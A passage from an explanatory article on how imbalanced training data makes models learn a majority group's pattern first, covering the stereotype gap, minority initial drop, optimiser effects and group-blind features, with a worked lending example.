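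The inequalities also imply that the curvature changes by less than δ/4 in any direction between θ̂₁ and θ̂, which is too little to turn an upward curve into a downward one. A minimum of the majority's loss is therefore paired with a minimum of the total loss, not with a saddle point.

### Group sizes and variability in linear regression

In linear regression, the model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. With squared loss, the curvature is constant, so M is zero and the exact gap is easy to calculate. Bachoc and colleagues use this case to show what determines the gap. Let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of majority and minority examples, Σ₁ and Σ₀ the covariance matrices of their features, and θ̂₁ and θ̂₀ the best coefficients for each group alone. The bound becomes

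‖θ̂₁ − θ̂‖ ≤ 4 × (n₀/n₁) × (largest variance in Σ₀ / smallest variance in Σ₁) × ‖θ̂₁ − θ̂₀‖,

where the variances are taken over all directions in the space of features. The first ratio compares the groups' sizes and the second compares how much their features vary.

Suppose there are 970 majority and 30 minority examples, both covariance matrices are the identity (every feature has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated), and the best coefficients for the majority, θ̂₁, and the minority, θ̂₀, are one unit apart. The bound is 4 × 30/970, or 0.124. The full-data solution is the average of the two groups' best coefficients weighted by group size, 0.97 θ̂₁ + 0.03 θ̂₀, so its distance from θ̂₁ is 0.03.

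The gap is small here because the full-data predictor is nearly stereotypical. With these covariances, a group's excess squared error equals the squared distance from its own optimum. The minority's excess error is 1 under the stereotypical predictor and 0.97² = 0.941 under the full-data predictor, so including the minority's data reduces it by only 5.9%. Similarly, the lender's group-blind model raises its prediction for applicants with a gap in employment from 40% to 41.2%, only 3% of the way to the minority's true rate of 80%.

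The second ratio can strengthen or reverse this result. An example far from the average on some feature has more influence on that feature's coefficient than an example close to it. If the model has one feature, centred at zero in both groups, the full-data coefficient moves from the majority's optimum towards the minority's by a fraction

n₀v₀ / (n₁v₁ + n₀v₀),

where v₁ and v₀ are the feature's variances in the two groups. The table applies this formula to the same 970 and 30 examples.

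| Variance in majority | Variance in minority | Movement towards minority's optimum | Reduction in minority's excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 4 | 11.0% | 20.8% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 75.6% | 94.0% |

In the last row, the minority still makes up only 3% of the data, but it largely determines the coefficient because the feature hardly varies in the majority. A feature that records how long ago someone moved from abroad might follow this pattern. The majority's examples contain little information about the coefficient, so fitting it to the minority barely increases the error on the majority.

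The theorem doesn't cover this row because its condition, τ < δ/8, requires the product of the two ratios to be below one eighth, and here the product is about 3.1. A small gap therefore requires both a small minority and majority data that constrain every direction in which the two groups disagree.

### A network that moved by 0.6%

Bachoc and colleagues also measured the stereotype gap in ResNet-18, a standard neural network for image recognition with about 11 million parameters. They used small photographs from the automobile and truck classes of the CIFAR collection. About 3% of the training images belonged to the minority class.

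The distance between the stereotypical predictor and the full-data predictor was 0.6723, or 0.6% of the length of the parameter vector. If the change were spread evenly, each parameter would have moved by about 0.0002, compared with a typical parameter size of about 0.03. Closing this small distance still took 469 epochs (passes through the training data).

In the linear example, a gap equal to 3% of the distance between the groups' optima left the minority with 94% of its excess error. The network's 0.6% isn't comparable to that 3%, because it is a fraction of the length of the network's parameter vector, which has no direct connection to the minority's errors. The 3% is a fraction of the distance to a predictor that would be right about the minority.

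A small move can change a network's predictions because many tiny changes add up. To a first approximation,

change in output ≈ Σᵢ (sensitivity of the output to parameter i) × (change in parameter i).

Suppose the output is the log-odds that a picture shows a truck, and that changing any one of the 11 million parameters by a full unit would change the output by 0.003. If each parameter moves by 0.0002 in the direction that raises the output, the effects add up to about 6.6, enough to raise the predicted probability of a truck from 3% to 96%. If the same small changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the output would typically change by about 0.002. The sensitivities are invented, but the example shows that the direction of a move can matter far more than its length. Gradient descent moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss, so the effects of its changes tend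 to add up for the examples the model is getting wrong.

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) shows an extreme version of this effect, called lazy training, in which a model can reach almost zero training loss while its parameters hardly change. It results from the scale of the model's output. If the output is zero at the start and is multiplied by a large factor α, training only needs to move the parameters by an amount proportional to 1/α. Multiplying the output by 1,000 thus lets the model learn the same outputs with roughly a thousandth of the movement.

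Lazy training shows that a network's predictions can change a lot while its parameters move little, but it may not explain the ResNet-18 result. Chizat and colleagues measure movement from a network's random starting point, whereas the stereotype gap is measured from a network already fitted to the majority. They also found that convolutional networks, the family ResNet-18 belongs to, perform worse on images when trained in the lazy regime, and concluded that lazy training probably doesn't explain why such networks succeed in practice.

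Work on language models gives more recent examples of small updates with large effects. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter language model using only rank-1 changes, the simplest kind of change to a weight matrix. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, a rank-1 change takes 10,000 numbers to specify, while an unrestricted change takes 25 million. The restricted model recovered 73–90% of the performance that full training achieved on reasoning benchmarks.

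Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, training just 13 parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model and reaching 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. This worked only with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Training on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. These two studies restrict the number of directions in which a model can change, not the distance it moves, so they support the general point but their results can't be compared with the 0.6% figure.

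### Distant models that behave alike

Parameter distance can also overstate how much two models' predictions differ, because models that are far apart can make the same predictions. For example, a tiny network might multiply a positive input by a weight a, set negative results to zero, and multiply the result by a second weight b. With a = 1 and b = 1, the output equals the input. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, the output still equals the input, although the two settings are about 9 units apart. Changing b to 0 in the first setting moves the parameters by only one unit but makes every output zero.

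*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes such symmetries in all the common types of network. For example, swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged. When a layer is followed by normalisation, which rescales its outputs to a standard range, multiplying the layer's weights by a positive constant does not change the normalised output.

ResNet-18 uses normalisation of this kind, so the denominator of the 0.6% is partly arbitrary. Multiplying the weights of one normalised layer by 10 in both predictors would leave their predictions unchanged, including those for the minority group. But it would change both the distance between the predictors and the length of their parameter vectors, generally by different factors, so the percentage could rise or fall.

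Networks trained from different random starting points can also have very different parameters but similar outputs. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) tracked three copies of a convolutional network trained on 5,000 CIFAR images. Their parameters started far apart and moved further apart, while their outputs followed a shared path at first and diverged only late in training. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), 50 transformer models trained on the same task agreed on an average of 99.2% of test predictions, and every pair agreed on more than 98.8%. Yet large barriers separated their parameters, meaning that the loss rises along the path between one model's parameters and another's.

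An agreement rate is a better measure of whether two predictors behave alike, but like any average, it can hide disagreement within a small group. The lender's stereotypical and representative predictors agree on 98.5% of applicants but disagree on half of the minority. A researcher has to compare the two predictors on the minority's cases alone to learn whether a small stereotype gap matters.

### Flat sets of minima

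Of these assumptions, large networks are most likely to violate the one about curvature. A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many parameter settings that fit the data equally well. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) shows that, in most cases, the points with zero loss, if any exist, form a surface whose dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of data points. For a network with 11 million parameters and 10,000 training images, that would leave nearly 11 million flat directions at each of these points.

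*The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) proves that networks whose layers are all wider than the number of data points have no isolated local minima. Practical networks are rarely that wide, so the earlier result applies more directly to them. The curvature is zero along a flat direction, so no positive δ satisfies the theorem's first assumption, and the theorem no longer pairs individual critical points.

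The model may need to move in a flat direction to learn about the minority. Suppose the lender adds a parameter that changes the prediction only for minority applicants with an employment gap. The majority's loss doesn't depend on this parameter, so it is flat in that direction. If the parameter is zero in the stereotypical predictor, ordinary training on all the data will set it to 0.4, which raises the prediction for these applicants from 40% to the correct 80%. The parameter would reach 0.4 whether the lender had 15 such applicants or 15,000, so the stereotype gap wouldn't shrink with the minority's share.

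Bachoc and colleagues respond to the problem of flat minima by pointing out that a small amount of regularisation can restore the Morse property. Regularisation adds a penalty on the size of the parameters to the loss, and this penalty gives flat directions some curvature. They cite Bottman, Cooper and Lerario (2023), in *How regularization affects the geometry of loss functions*, who prove that for almost any choice of penalties ε₁ to ε_d, adding

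ε₁θ₁² + ε₂θ₂² + … + ε_dθ_d²

turns the loss of a network with smooth activation functions into a Morse function. An activation function is the nonlinear step that a network applies to each neuron's output.

This theorem gives each parameter its own penalty. Standard weight decay applies the same penalty to all of them, and Bottman and colleagues prove that this is not enough for a class of networks without nonlinear steps. In such a network, the next layer can undo a rotation of one layer's outputs. The rotation changes neither the predictions nor the sum of the squared weights, so a continuous family of equally good solutions remains. They conjecture that weight decay is enough for nonlinear networks. Their results also exclude ReLU, the activation function that sets negative values to zero, because its graph has a sharp corner. ResNet-18 normally uses ReLU, and Bachoc and colleagues trained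 theirs without weight decay, so the cited result doesn't apply to their experiment.

Even where regularisation makes the loss a Morse function, the theorem may not be useful if the penalty is small. The theorem applies only if the minority's influence τ is below δ/8, and a weak penalty gives a small δ. Suppose the lender's model has a penalty of εc² on the new parameter, c, and the penalty counts as part of the majority's loss. With ε = 0.001, the full-data predictor is nearly correct about minority applicants with a gap, giving them a 77.5% chance of repaying. But the theorem would apply only if these applicants made up less than about 1 in 16,000 of the data, and they make up 15 in 1,000.

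With the original 15 applicants, ε would have to exceed 0.24. At that strength, the prediction is only about 43%, because the penalty suppresses most of the correction the parameter would otherwise provide. The theorem then holds for the regularised model, and its two predictors are close, but the regularisation has made the full-data predictor stereotypical.

The measured gap can be small even when the loss landscape is flat. If training starts from the stereotypical predictor and many parameter settings fit all the data, gradient descent may stop at one close to where it started. The 0.6% distance is compatible with both this explanation and the theorem, so it doesn't establish that the theorem's mechanism is at work in ResNet-18.

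### When the minority is a whole class

The ResNet-18 experiment also defines groups differently from the lender's problem. The lender's majority includes both people who repay and people who default, so a model fitted to the majority learns how features relate to outcomes. In the experiment with automobiles and trucks, the minority is one of the two classes. The majority-only model is therefore trained on a single class and can reach a low loss by giving the same answer for every image.

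The full-data predictor had to learn to distinguish automobiles from trucks, a task the stereotypical predictor had never faced. The stereotypical predictor's errors on the minority are therefore not evidence that it carried a pattern over from one group to another. This difference in tasks makes the small parameter distance a more remarkable example of how much behaviour can change when parameters change little, but a less informative one about groups whose members share the same set of possible outcomes.

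Without weight decay, the majority's loss also has no critical point when every example has the same label, so the θ̂₁ that the theorem requires does not exist. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, falls whenever the model assigns a higher probability to the correct class. With only one label, increasing the constant that the network adds to that class's score always lowers the loss, and the slope never reaches zero at any finite setting.

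The total loss can have the same problem. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that a linear classifier has no finite critical point under losses of this type if some setting of its weights classifies every training example correctly. Similarly, if a neural network classifies every training image correctly, enlarging the weights and constants in its last layer makes it more confident and lowers the loss. With such a loss, a measured stereotype gap is the distance between two points where training stopped, and stopping later could change the gap.

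A closer test of the theorem would use groups that each contain several classes, and enough weight decay for the critical points to exist. The satellite images that Bachoc and colleagues divide by colour could be used, as long as the bluish images include more than one type of land. Measuring how often the two predictors disagree on bluish images would then show directly whether a small distance in parameters left the minority's predictions unchanged.

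## Why training learns the majority's pattern first

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a model, starts from some setting of the parameters and improves it in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient of the total loss, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and moves a short way in the opposite direction:

new θ = θ − η ∇L(θ).

The step size η, also called the learning rate, controls how far each step goes. If training runs long enough, it converges to the stereotypical predictor when it uses only the majority's data and to the full-data predictor when it uses all the data. Developers usually stop earlier, so the model they get depends on the path training takes as well as on where it would end up.

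### How the majority sets the direction

The total gradient is the sum of the two groups' gradients, ∇L₁ + ∇L₀. If every example's gradient is the same size and the gradients within each group point in the same direction, the gradient from the lender's 970 majority applicants is about 32 times as large as the gradient from the 30 minority applicants.

A small step along the total gradient lowers the majority's loss if

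∇L · ∇L₁ = ‖∇L₁‖² + ∇L₀ · ∇L₁ > 0.

The second term hurts the majority most when the minority's gradient points in exactly the opposite direction to the majority's, and it then equals −‖∇L₀‖ ‖∇L₁‖. Even then, the sum is positive as long as the majority's gradient is longer. So a step can fail to help the majority only where the minority's gradient is at least as long as the majority's.

Bachoc and colleagues formalize this observation in their second theorem. Under the previous section's assumptions, the minority's slope never exceeds τ, and the majority's loss has a curvature of at least δ wherever its slope is small. Any point where the majority's slope is at most τ must then lie within about 2τ/δ of one of the majority's critical points. Training on all the data can therefore fail to improve the majority's loss only in small balls around those points, and the balls shrink as the minority's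 influence does.

Outside the balls, each small step improves the model's fit to the majority. It may also improve the fit to the minority, if similar changes help both groups. Steps that improve the fit to the minority but worsen the fit to the majority can't happen until training enters a ball. The balls fill very little of the parameter space, but training eventually reaches one because the full-data predictor lies inside it.

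### A path with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter, the majority's best value is 0, the minority's is 1, and the minority's loss has 0.01 times the weight of the majority's:

L(θ) = ½θ² + 0.01 × ½(θ − 1)².

The full-data gradient is 1.01θ − 0.01, which is zero at the full-data predictor, θ = 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. The majority's gradient is θ, which has the opposite sign only when θ is between 0 and about 0.0099. Training therefore increases the majority's loss only between the stereotypical predictor, at θ = 0, and the full-data predictor.

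Training starts at −1.98 and uses a step size of 0.01. The stereotypical predictor is at 0, and the starting point is 200 times as far from it as the full-data predictor is. Each step closes about 1.01% of the remaining distance to the full-data predictor. Training reaches the stereotypical predictor once this distance has shrunk by a factor of 201, which takes about ln(201)/0.0101, or 525, steps. Closing 99% of the distance that is left takes about ln(100)/0.0101, or 456, more steps.

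The second stage takes almost as long as the first but barely helps the minority. The squared distance between θ and the minority's best value falls from 8.9 to 1 in the first stage and from 1 to 0.98 in the second. Most of the minority's improvement comes while the model is learning from the majority, because raising θ from this starting point moves it toward both groups' best values.

If training instead begins at θ = 1, the model is already perfect for the minority, and every step makes it worse for that group until the squared distance reaches 0.98. The path approaches the full-data predictor from the other side and never passes through the stereotypical one. The theorem guarantees that the majority improves almost everywhere, but not that training reaches the stereotypical predictor first.

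### When the minority gets worse before it gets better

The condition for the minority's loss to fall mirrors the one for the majority. In terms of the angle between the two gradients, it is

1 + cos(angle) × ‖∇L₁‖ / ‖∇L₀‖ > 0.

Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, trace the slow learning of minority classes to this kind of competition between classes, and link the size of the slowdown to the imbalance ratio. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *INO-SGD*, restate the condition and explain how it changes during training. At first the model predicts poorly for everyone, so every example has a large gradient, and the majority's total gradient is much longer because the majority has more examples. With the lender's ratio of 32, the minority's loss rises if the angle between the two groups' gradients exceeds about 91.8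 degrees, so even a slight conflict is enough to raise it. As the model approaches the majority's optimum, the majority's gradient shrinks. Once it is shorter than the minority's, the minority's loss falls at any angle.

The resulting dip in the minority's performance is called the minority initial drop, and it can occur even when the model can represent both groups perfectly. Suppose the lender's model gives applicants with an employment gap a score s and adds a correction c for minority members. The correct values are s = 0.4 and c = 0.4. Training starts at s = 0.6 and c = 0 and minimizes the average squared loss over all 1,000 applicants with a step size of 0.1.

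| Steps | Prediction for majority with a gap | Prediction for minority with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 28 | 42% | 45% |
| 93 | 41% | 50% |
| 1,262 | 40% | 79% |
| True rate | 40% | 80% |

The 485 majority applicants quickly lower the shared score, which also moves the minority's prediction down, away from the true rate. The correction grows slowly because only 15 applicants affect it. At step 28, the majority's prediction is within about two points of the true rate, while the minority's is at its least accurate. With a 50% threshold, the lender would refuse every minority applicant with a gap from step 8 until step 93, although their predictions eventually become accurate in the same training run.

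Rangachari Anand and colleagues described a phase like this in 1993, and two recent studies found it again. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, trained networks on 30 imbalanced datasets with two classes each. Accuracy on the majority class reached at least 99% within three epochs. On most of the datasets, accuracy on the minority class fell to 0% early in training because the networks were putting every example in the majority class. It later rose, and the networks eventually fitted nearly all of their training examples. A later section discusses whether such late gains hold on new data. On three balanced datasets made from measurements of iris flowers, the networks learned both classes at about the same speed.

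*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) reports the same pattern for handwritten digits, where two classes had ten times as many examples as two others. The loss on the minority classes rose at first, and accuracy on them began to improve only after 100 steps. Giving minority examples more weight made the model learn both groups at a similar pace.

Mustapha and colleagues found exceptions. In one dataset, the majority class was 110 times larger than the minority class, but the classes formed well-separated clusters, and the network learned both equally fast. In another, with a similar ratio but less separation, the minority class had more than 1,290 examples. The network learned that class more slowly, but its accuracy on that class never collapsed. Minority-class accuracy did collapse in a dataset with a ratio of only 36, which had just 7 minority examples out of 281.

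Mustapha and colleagues suggest that larger minority samples carry more useful information. Another possible explanation is how they trained the networks. Each training step used a batch containing between 1/32 and 1/100 of the data. The smallest dataset had so few minority examples that most batches contained none, so most steps were based only on the majority. A typical batch from the dataset with 1,290 minority examples would have contained ten or more. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

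Tian and colleagues studied a case where a developer cannot always wait for the drop in the minority's accuracy to end. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record, and every training step uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. Training may therefore have to stop while the minority's results are still poor. Tian and colleagues also show that a group can suffer the drop without being small. If the owners of one group's records ask for stronger privacy, the algorithm samples those records less often or shrinks their gradients, so the group has little influence on the parameters even if it supplies half of the data.

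### How long catching up takes

Bachoc and colleagues measured the delay in neural networks. In one comparison, overall accuracy reached its stopping threshold after 100 epochs, but accuracy on the minority group took 140. On a third path, which they call unlucky, it took 600.

The unlucky case was constructed so that training passes through the stereotypical predictor. It shows how long the delay can be, but it doesn't show how often the delay occurs in ordinary training. This distinction matters because, in the one-parameter example, training passes through the stereotype from one starting point and never reaches it from another.

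To compare datasets, Bachoc and colleagues use the catch-up overcost:

overcost = (time for the minority to reach the threshold − time for overall accuracy to reach it) / (time for overall accuracy to reach it).

The run that took 100 and then 140 epochs has an overcost of 40%, and the unlucky run has one of 500%. On CIFAR-10, with one class of pictures made rare, the overcost ran from 145% to 450% at the most severe imbalance. It was 45% on EuroSAT, the satellite images with a bluish minority, and 416% on the Adult income data. At 416%, a developer who stops when overall accuracy reaches the threshold has done less than a fifth of the training the minority needs.

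The size of the minority affects the measured overcost, but it doesn't appear in the lower bound that Bachoc and colleagues prove for the catch-up time. It also has little effect on the catch-up time in the one-parameter example, where closing 99% of the gap between the two predictors takes about 456 steps when the minority's weight is 0.01 and about 460 when it is 0.0001. A smaller minority narrows the gap, but training also crosses it more slowly, and the two effects nearly cancel.

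The lender's model with a correction behaves differently because only minority applicants affect the correction, so it grows more slowly when there are fewer of them. With 5 minority applicants instead of 15, getting within a point of their true rate would take about 3,700 steps instead of 1,262. The theorem excludes flat directions like this one, but large networks can have many of them. The measured delays also depend on when accuracy crosses a threshold, which need not happen at a fixed fraction of the distance between the predictors. The lower bound is therefore compatible with the experiments but explains little about how the overcost varies.

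### When the favoured group changes during training

Which group a model learns first depends on more than group size. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) study a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each group's features form a cloud of points with its own centre and variance, and each group has its own true rule for turning features into one of two labels. A single linear model trains on one new example per step. When there are many features, a small set of equations describes each group's error throughout training.

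When the clouds share a centre, the early and late stages follow different rules. Let Δ₁ and Δ₀ be the variances of the majority's and the minority's features, and let T measure how similar the two true rules are, with 1 meaning identical. At the start of training, the ratio of the speeds at which the two groups' losses fall lies between

T × √(Δ₁/Δ₀) and (1/T) × √(Δ₁/Δ₀).

If the rules are similar, T is close to 1 and the group whose features vary more learns faster, whatever its size. With small steps, the model eventually favours the group with the larger value of

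share of the data × √variance.

Suppose the minority makes up 25% of the data and has a variance of 4, the majority has a variance of 1, and T is 0.9. The minority's loss falls about twice as fast at first. The two loss curves later cross, and the model ends up favouring the majority, because the majority's share of the data times its standard deviation (0.75 × 1) is larger than the minority's (0.25 × 2).

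If the groups' clouds have different centres, an extra stage can come before the other two. One label may be more common than the other within each group, and the model can exploit this by learning roughly where the centres are. It learns this shortcut on a timescale of 1/(η(v + Δ)), where v measures how far apart the centres are and Δ is the average variance. It learns the true rules on a timescale of 1/(ηΔ). In one case, v is 16 and Δ is 0.1, so the model learns the shortcut 161 times faster than the true rules. The shortcut classified 90% of the examples correctly before the model moved on.

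In another case, 75% of the examples belonged to a group with a variance of 0.1, and the rest to a group with a variance of 0.5. The model first favoured the larger group because of the shortcut, then the smaller one because of its variance, and finally the larger one again. A developer who compared the groups only once during training could have concluded that the model favoured either group, depending on when they checked.

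Jain and colleagues checked these predictions on small neural networks. In one test, a network had to detect whether a handwritten digit was rotated. The digits were split into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. One group made up only 10% of the images but had five times the contrast of the other. The network did better on this small group early in training and on the large group later. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the network at first did better on a group with 20% of the images because those images were brighter. Changing the group sizes barely affected the learning curves until late in training.

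This result is compatible with the claim that the majority dominates from the start, because the two concern different situations. As the previous section explained, a minority with very high variance can fall outside the theorem of Bachoc and colleagues. The two rules in the model of Jain and colleagues are also usually similar, with T at 0.9, so most of what helps one group helps the other, and group size has little effect early on. At T = 0.1, the two limits on the speed ratio differ by a factor of 100, so group size can have a large effect from the first step. A minority like the lender's, whose pattern differs sharply from the majority's and whose features vary no more than the majority's, is closer to the situation that Bachoc and colleagues describe.

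### Why the optimiser might matter

Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to the slope of the loss for that parameter, so a parameter that matters only to a small group moves slowly. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, does the same using a random batch of examples at each step. AdamW instead divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its slope, so parameters with small slopes move almost as fast as those with large ones. Muon, a newer method, rescales the update to a whole matrix of weights so that no single direction dominates.

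In sign descent, the simplest version of this idea, every parameter moves by the same amount and the slope determines only the direction. In the lender's model with a correction, sign descent with a step size of 0.01 takes about 20 steps to lower the shared score from 0.6 to 0.4 and raise the correction from 0 to 0.2. During those steps, the prediction for minority applicants with a gap stays near 60% instead of dropping, and it then climbs to 80% over the next 20. This would take the same time with 5 such applicants as with 15. It works because every step uses all the data, whereas many small random batches would contain no minority applicant to push the correction upwards.

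Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, study the effect in general. They assume that nobody knows which examples form the minority, only that its influence is limited by a number ψ, roughly its share of the data times how quickly the slope of its loss can change. They then ask when training first reaches a point where some minority of that strength could be gaining at the majority's expense. Before this entry time, every possible majority benefits from each step. For gradient descent, entry happens when

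‖∇L(θ)‖ < ψ(‖θ‖ + D),

where D is a positive constant.

The bound on the entry time follows from how fast the loss must fall until then. Under gradient descent, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. Before entry the gradient is at least ψD long, so the loss falls by at least ψ²D² per unit of time. It cannot fall by more than the difference between its starting value and its minimum, which gives

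entry time ≤ (starting loss − minimum loss) / (ψ²D²).

Under sign descent, the loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of the absolute slopes, which before entry is at least ψDm. Here m is the square root of the number of parameters with a nonzero slope, averaged over the time before entry. The bound is then

entry time ≤ (starting loss − minimum loss) / (ψDm).

Spectral descent, the idealised form of Muon, has a similar bound, with the rank of the gradient matrix in place of the number of parameters. If ψ becomes ten times smaller, the bound grows a hundredfold for gradient descent but only tenfold for sign and spectral descent. The bound for Newton's method grows only with the logarithm of 1/ψ, but the method also uses the curvature, which makes it impractical for large networks.

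Lezane and colleagues note that because these are upper bounds, comparing them does not prove that sign descent always enters earlier on the same problem. They construct examples in which the entry times grow at these rates, but many problems are easier. In the one-parameter example, where the loss is a simple bowl, reducing the minority's weight from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach the stereotype from 525 to about 755, far less than a hundredfold increase.

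Times are also hard to compare because optimisers use different step sizes. Published step sizes differ across optimisers by a factor of about 20 in image classification and about 700 in language modelling, and the second factor could easily hide a theoretical advantage. Finally, entry means only that some possible minority has begun to count, which may not be the group a developer cares about.

Lezane and colleagues tested the theory on two linear regression problems, where they could compute entry times directly. The bounds suggest that the ratio of gradient descent's entry time to sign descent's should grow roughly as √d/ψ, where d is the number of parameters. The measured ratio grew as d^0.65/ψ^0.90 on superconductor data and as d^0.51/ψ^0.37 on song release-year data. When ψ falls tenfold, sign descent's advantage therefore grows about 8-fold in the first problem and 2.3-fold in the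 second. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but the second is well short of the roughly tenfold increase the theory predicts.

### What SGD, AdamW and Muon did in practice

For larger models, Lezane and colleagues compared accuracy instead of entry times. On Covertype, a dataset of about 581,000 patches of forest, the models had to separate lodgepole pine from all other types of tree. The hidden minority was aspen, which made up 1.6% of the data. On CIFAR-10, they repeated Bachoc and colleagues' set-up with a reduced number of car pictures. The accuracies below are averaged over training, but only over the first 30 iterations for CIFAR-10, because both groups reach 99% after iteration 40. The last column divides the minority's average error rate by the majority's.

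| Data and optimiser | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype, SGD | 88.25% | 51.40% | 4.1 |
| Covertype, AdamW | 90.99% | 63.93% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, SGD | 92.92% | 86.04% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, AdamW | 95.45% | 91.82% | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Muon | 98.39% | 96.48% | 2.2 |

Changing the optimiser helps the minority much more than the majority, measured in percentage points. On Covertype, replacing SGD with AdamW adds 12.5 points for aspen and 2.7 for the majority. This appears to conflict with Bachoc and colleagues' 2025 finding that AdamW's catch-up overcost was no smaller than SGD's.

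The two results use different measures. Suppose that with SGD, overall accuracy reaches a threshold after 20 epochs and minority accuracy reaches it after 50, and that AdamW halves these times to 10 and 25. The overcost is 150% in both cases, because it is the minority's delay as a percentage of the time overall accuracy took in the same run. But if a researcher averages minority accuracy over the first 30 epochs, AdamW will look much better, because only AdamW reaches the minority threshold within that period.

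The ratios of error rates support this explanation. They hardly differ between optimisers on either dataset, and Muon, which has the highest accuracy for both groups, has the highest ratio. AdamW and Muon seem to have made training faster for both groups, which helps the minority most in absolute terms because the model had the most left to learn about it. A developer with a fixed training budget would benefit from this, but one who stops as soon as overall accuracy reaches a target would lose much of the benefit, because the faster optimiser would reach the target sooner.

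These classification tests also used an unusual version of AdamW. AdamW normally averages gradients over many recent steps, but Lezane and colleagues turned this averaging off to stay close to their theory. Without it, each parameter's gradient is divided by its own size, which leaves little more than its sign. The results may not apply to AdamW with its usual settings.

The optimisers differed more strikingly in language modelling. Lezane and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and treated the rarest 5% of tokens (words or pieces of words) as the minority. The loss on common tokens fell steadily with all three optimisers. The loss on rare tokens rose throughout the experiment with SGD, but with AdamW and Muon it rose at first and then fell. Rescaling the steps therefore didn't stop the model from initially getting worse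 on the minority. Mustapha and colleagues had also used Adam, a close relative of AdamW, to train the networks whose minority accuracy fell to 0%.

Faster training overall might also explain part of this difference. The SGD run used a step size of 0.02, while Lezane and colleagues list a published setting of about 0.1 for SGD on a similar model, so a better-tuned run might have reached the turning point. By step 2,000, the model trained with Muon had a lower loss on rare tokens than a fully trained GPT-2 of the same size, but a higher loss on common tokens. Lezane and colleagues suggest that this trade-off might reverse later in training.

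## When the model cannot tell the groups apart or cannot fit both

Longer training and better optimisers only help if the full-data predictor, where training ends up, is right about the minority. The three obstacles to this that Liu and colleagues identify correspond to three parts of a trained model's excess risk under squared loss:

excess risk = (loss of trained model − loss of best model of its type) + (loss of best model of its type − loss of best predictor using the features) + average of Var(true rate | features).

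The third term measures how much the true rate differs between groups among people with the same features. Unlimited data removes only the first term. Reducing the second requires a more flexible model, and reducing the third requires better features.

### The best prediction without group membership

If group membership is not an input, the best prediction for someone with features x is

E[Y | x] = (1 − w) × r₁ + w × r₀,

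where r₁ and r₀ are the true rates for majority and minority members with those features, and w is the minority's share of the people who have them. For the lender's applicants with an employment gap, w is 15/500 = 0.03, so the prediction is 0.97 × 40% + 0.03 × 80% = 41.2%. A million applicants in the same proportions would give the same answer.

The prediction changes if other features help indicate which group an applicant belongs to. Suppose the lender also records whether applicants have ever had a foreign bank account, and 80% of minority applicants have. Within each group, having had an account is unrelated to gaps and repayment. How much this feature helps the model then depends on how rare such accounts are in the majority.

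| Majority applicants with a foreign account | Prediction with a gap and an account | Prediction with a gap but no account |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| 8% | 49.4% | 40.3% |
| 0.8% | 70.2% | 40.2% |
| 0.08% | 78.7% | 40.2% |

With a 50% threshold, the lender starts approving applicants who have both a gap and an account once accounts are about 11 times as common in the minority as in the majority. Minority applicants without an account get slightly worse predictions than before, because they look even more like the majority.

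Several weak clues can replace a strong one. If each clue is twice as common in the minority, and the clues are independent within each group, the model predicts 59.9% for an applicant with a gap and five clues, and 78.8% for an applicant with a gap and ten. This may be why calibration hardly changed when Liu and colleagues removed the group label in a test on the Adult income data.

For two groups, the variance in the third part of the excess risk is w(1 − w)(r₁ − r₀)². It is zero if the features reveal the group or if the groups have the same true rate given the features. Suppose the lender asks why each applicant has a gap. In both groups, 35% repay after a dismissal and 85% after a move from abroad. Moves account for 10% of gaps in the majority and 90% in the minority, so the overall repayment rates are still 40% and 80%. A model that uses the reason but not the group predicts the right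 rates for both groups. It is also more informative than a model that uses only the group and the gap, because it predicts 85% instead of 40% for majority applicants who moved from abroad.

In medical data, ordinary features don't always prevent a model from misjudging a minority group's risk. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) used records of 477,558 patients, of whom 94.3% were white, 2.1% Asian and 1.6% Black. A diabetes model without ethnicity underestimated risk for the Asian and Black patients. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) found a similar error in models without race, even when they included family history and other factors. Those features evidently neither identified the minority patients well enough nor explained why their risk was higher.

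### A model too simple for two patterns

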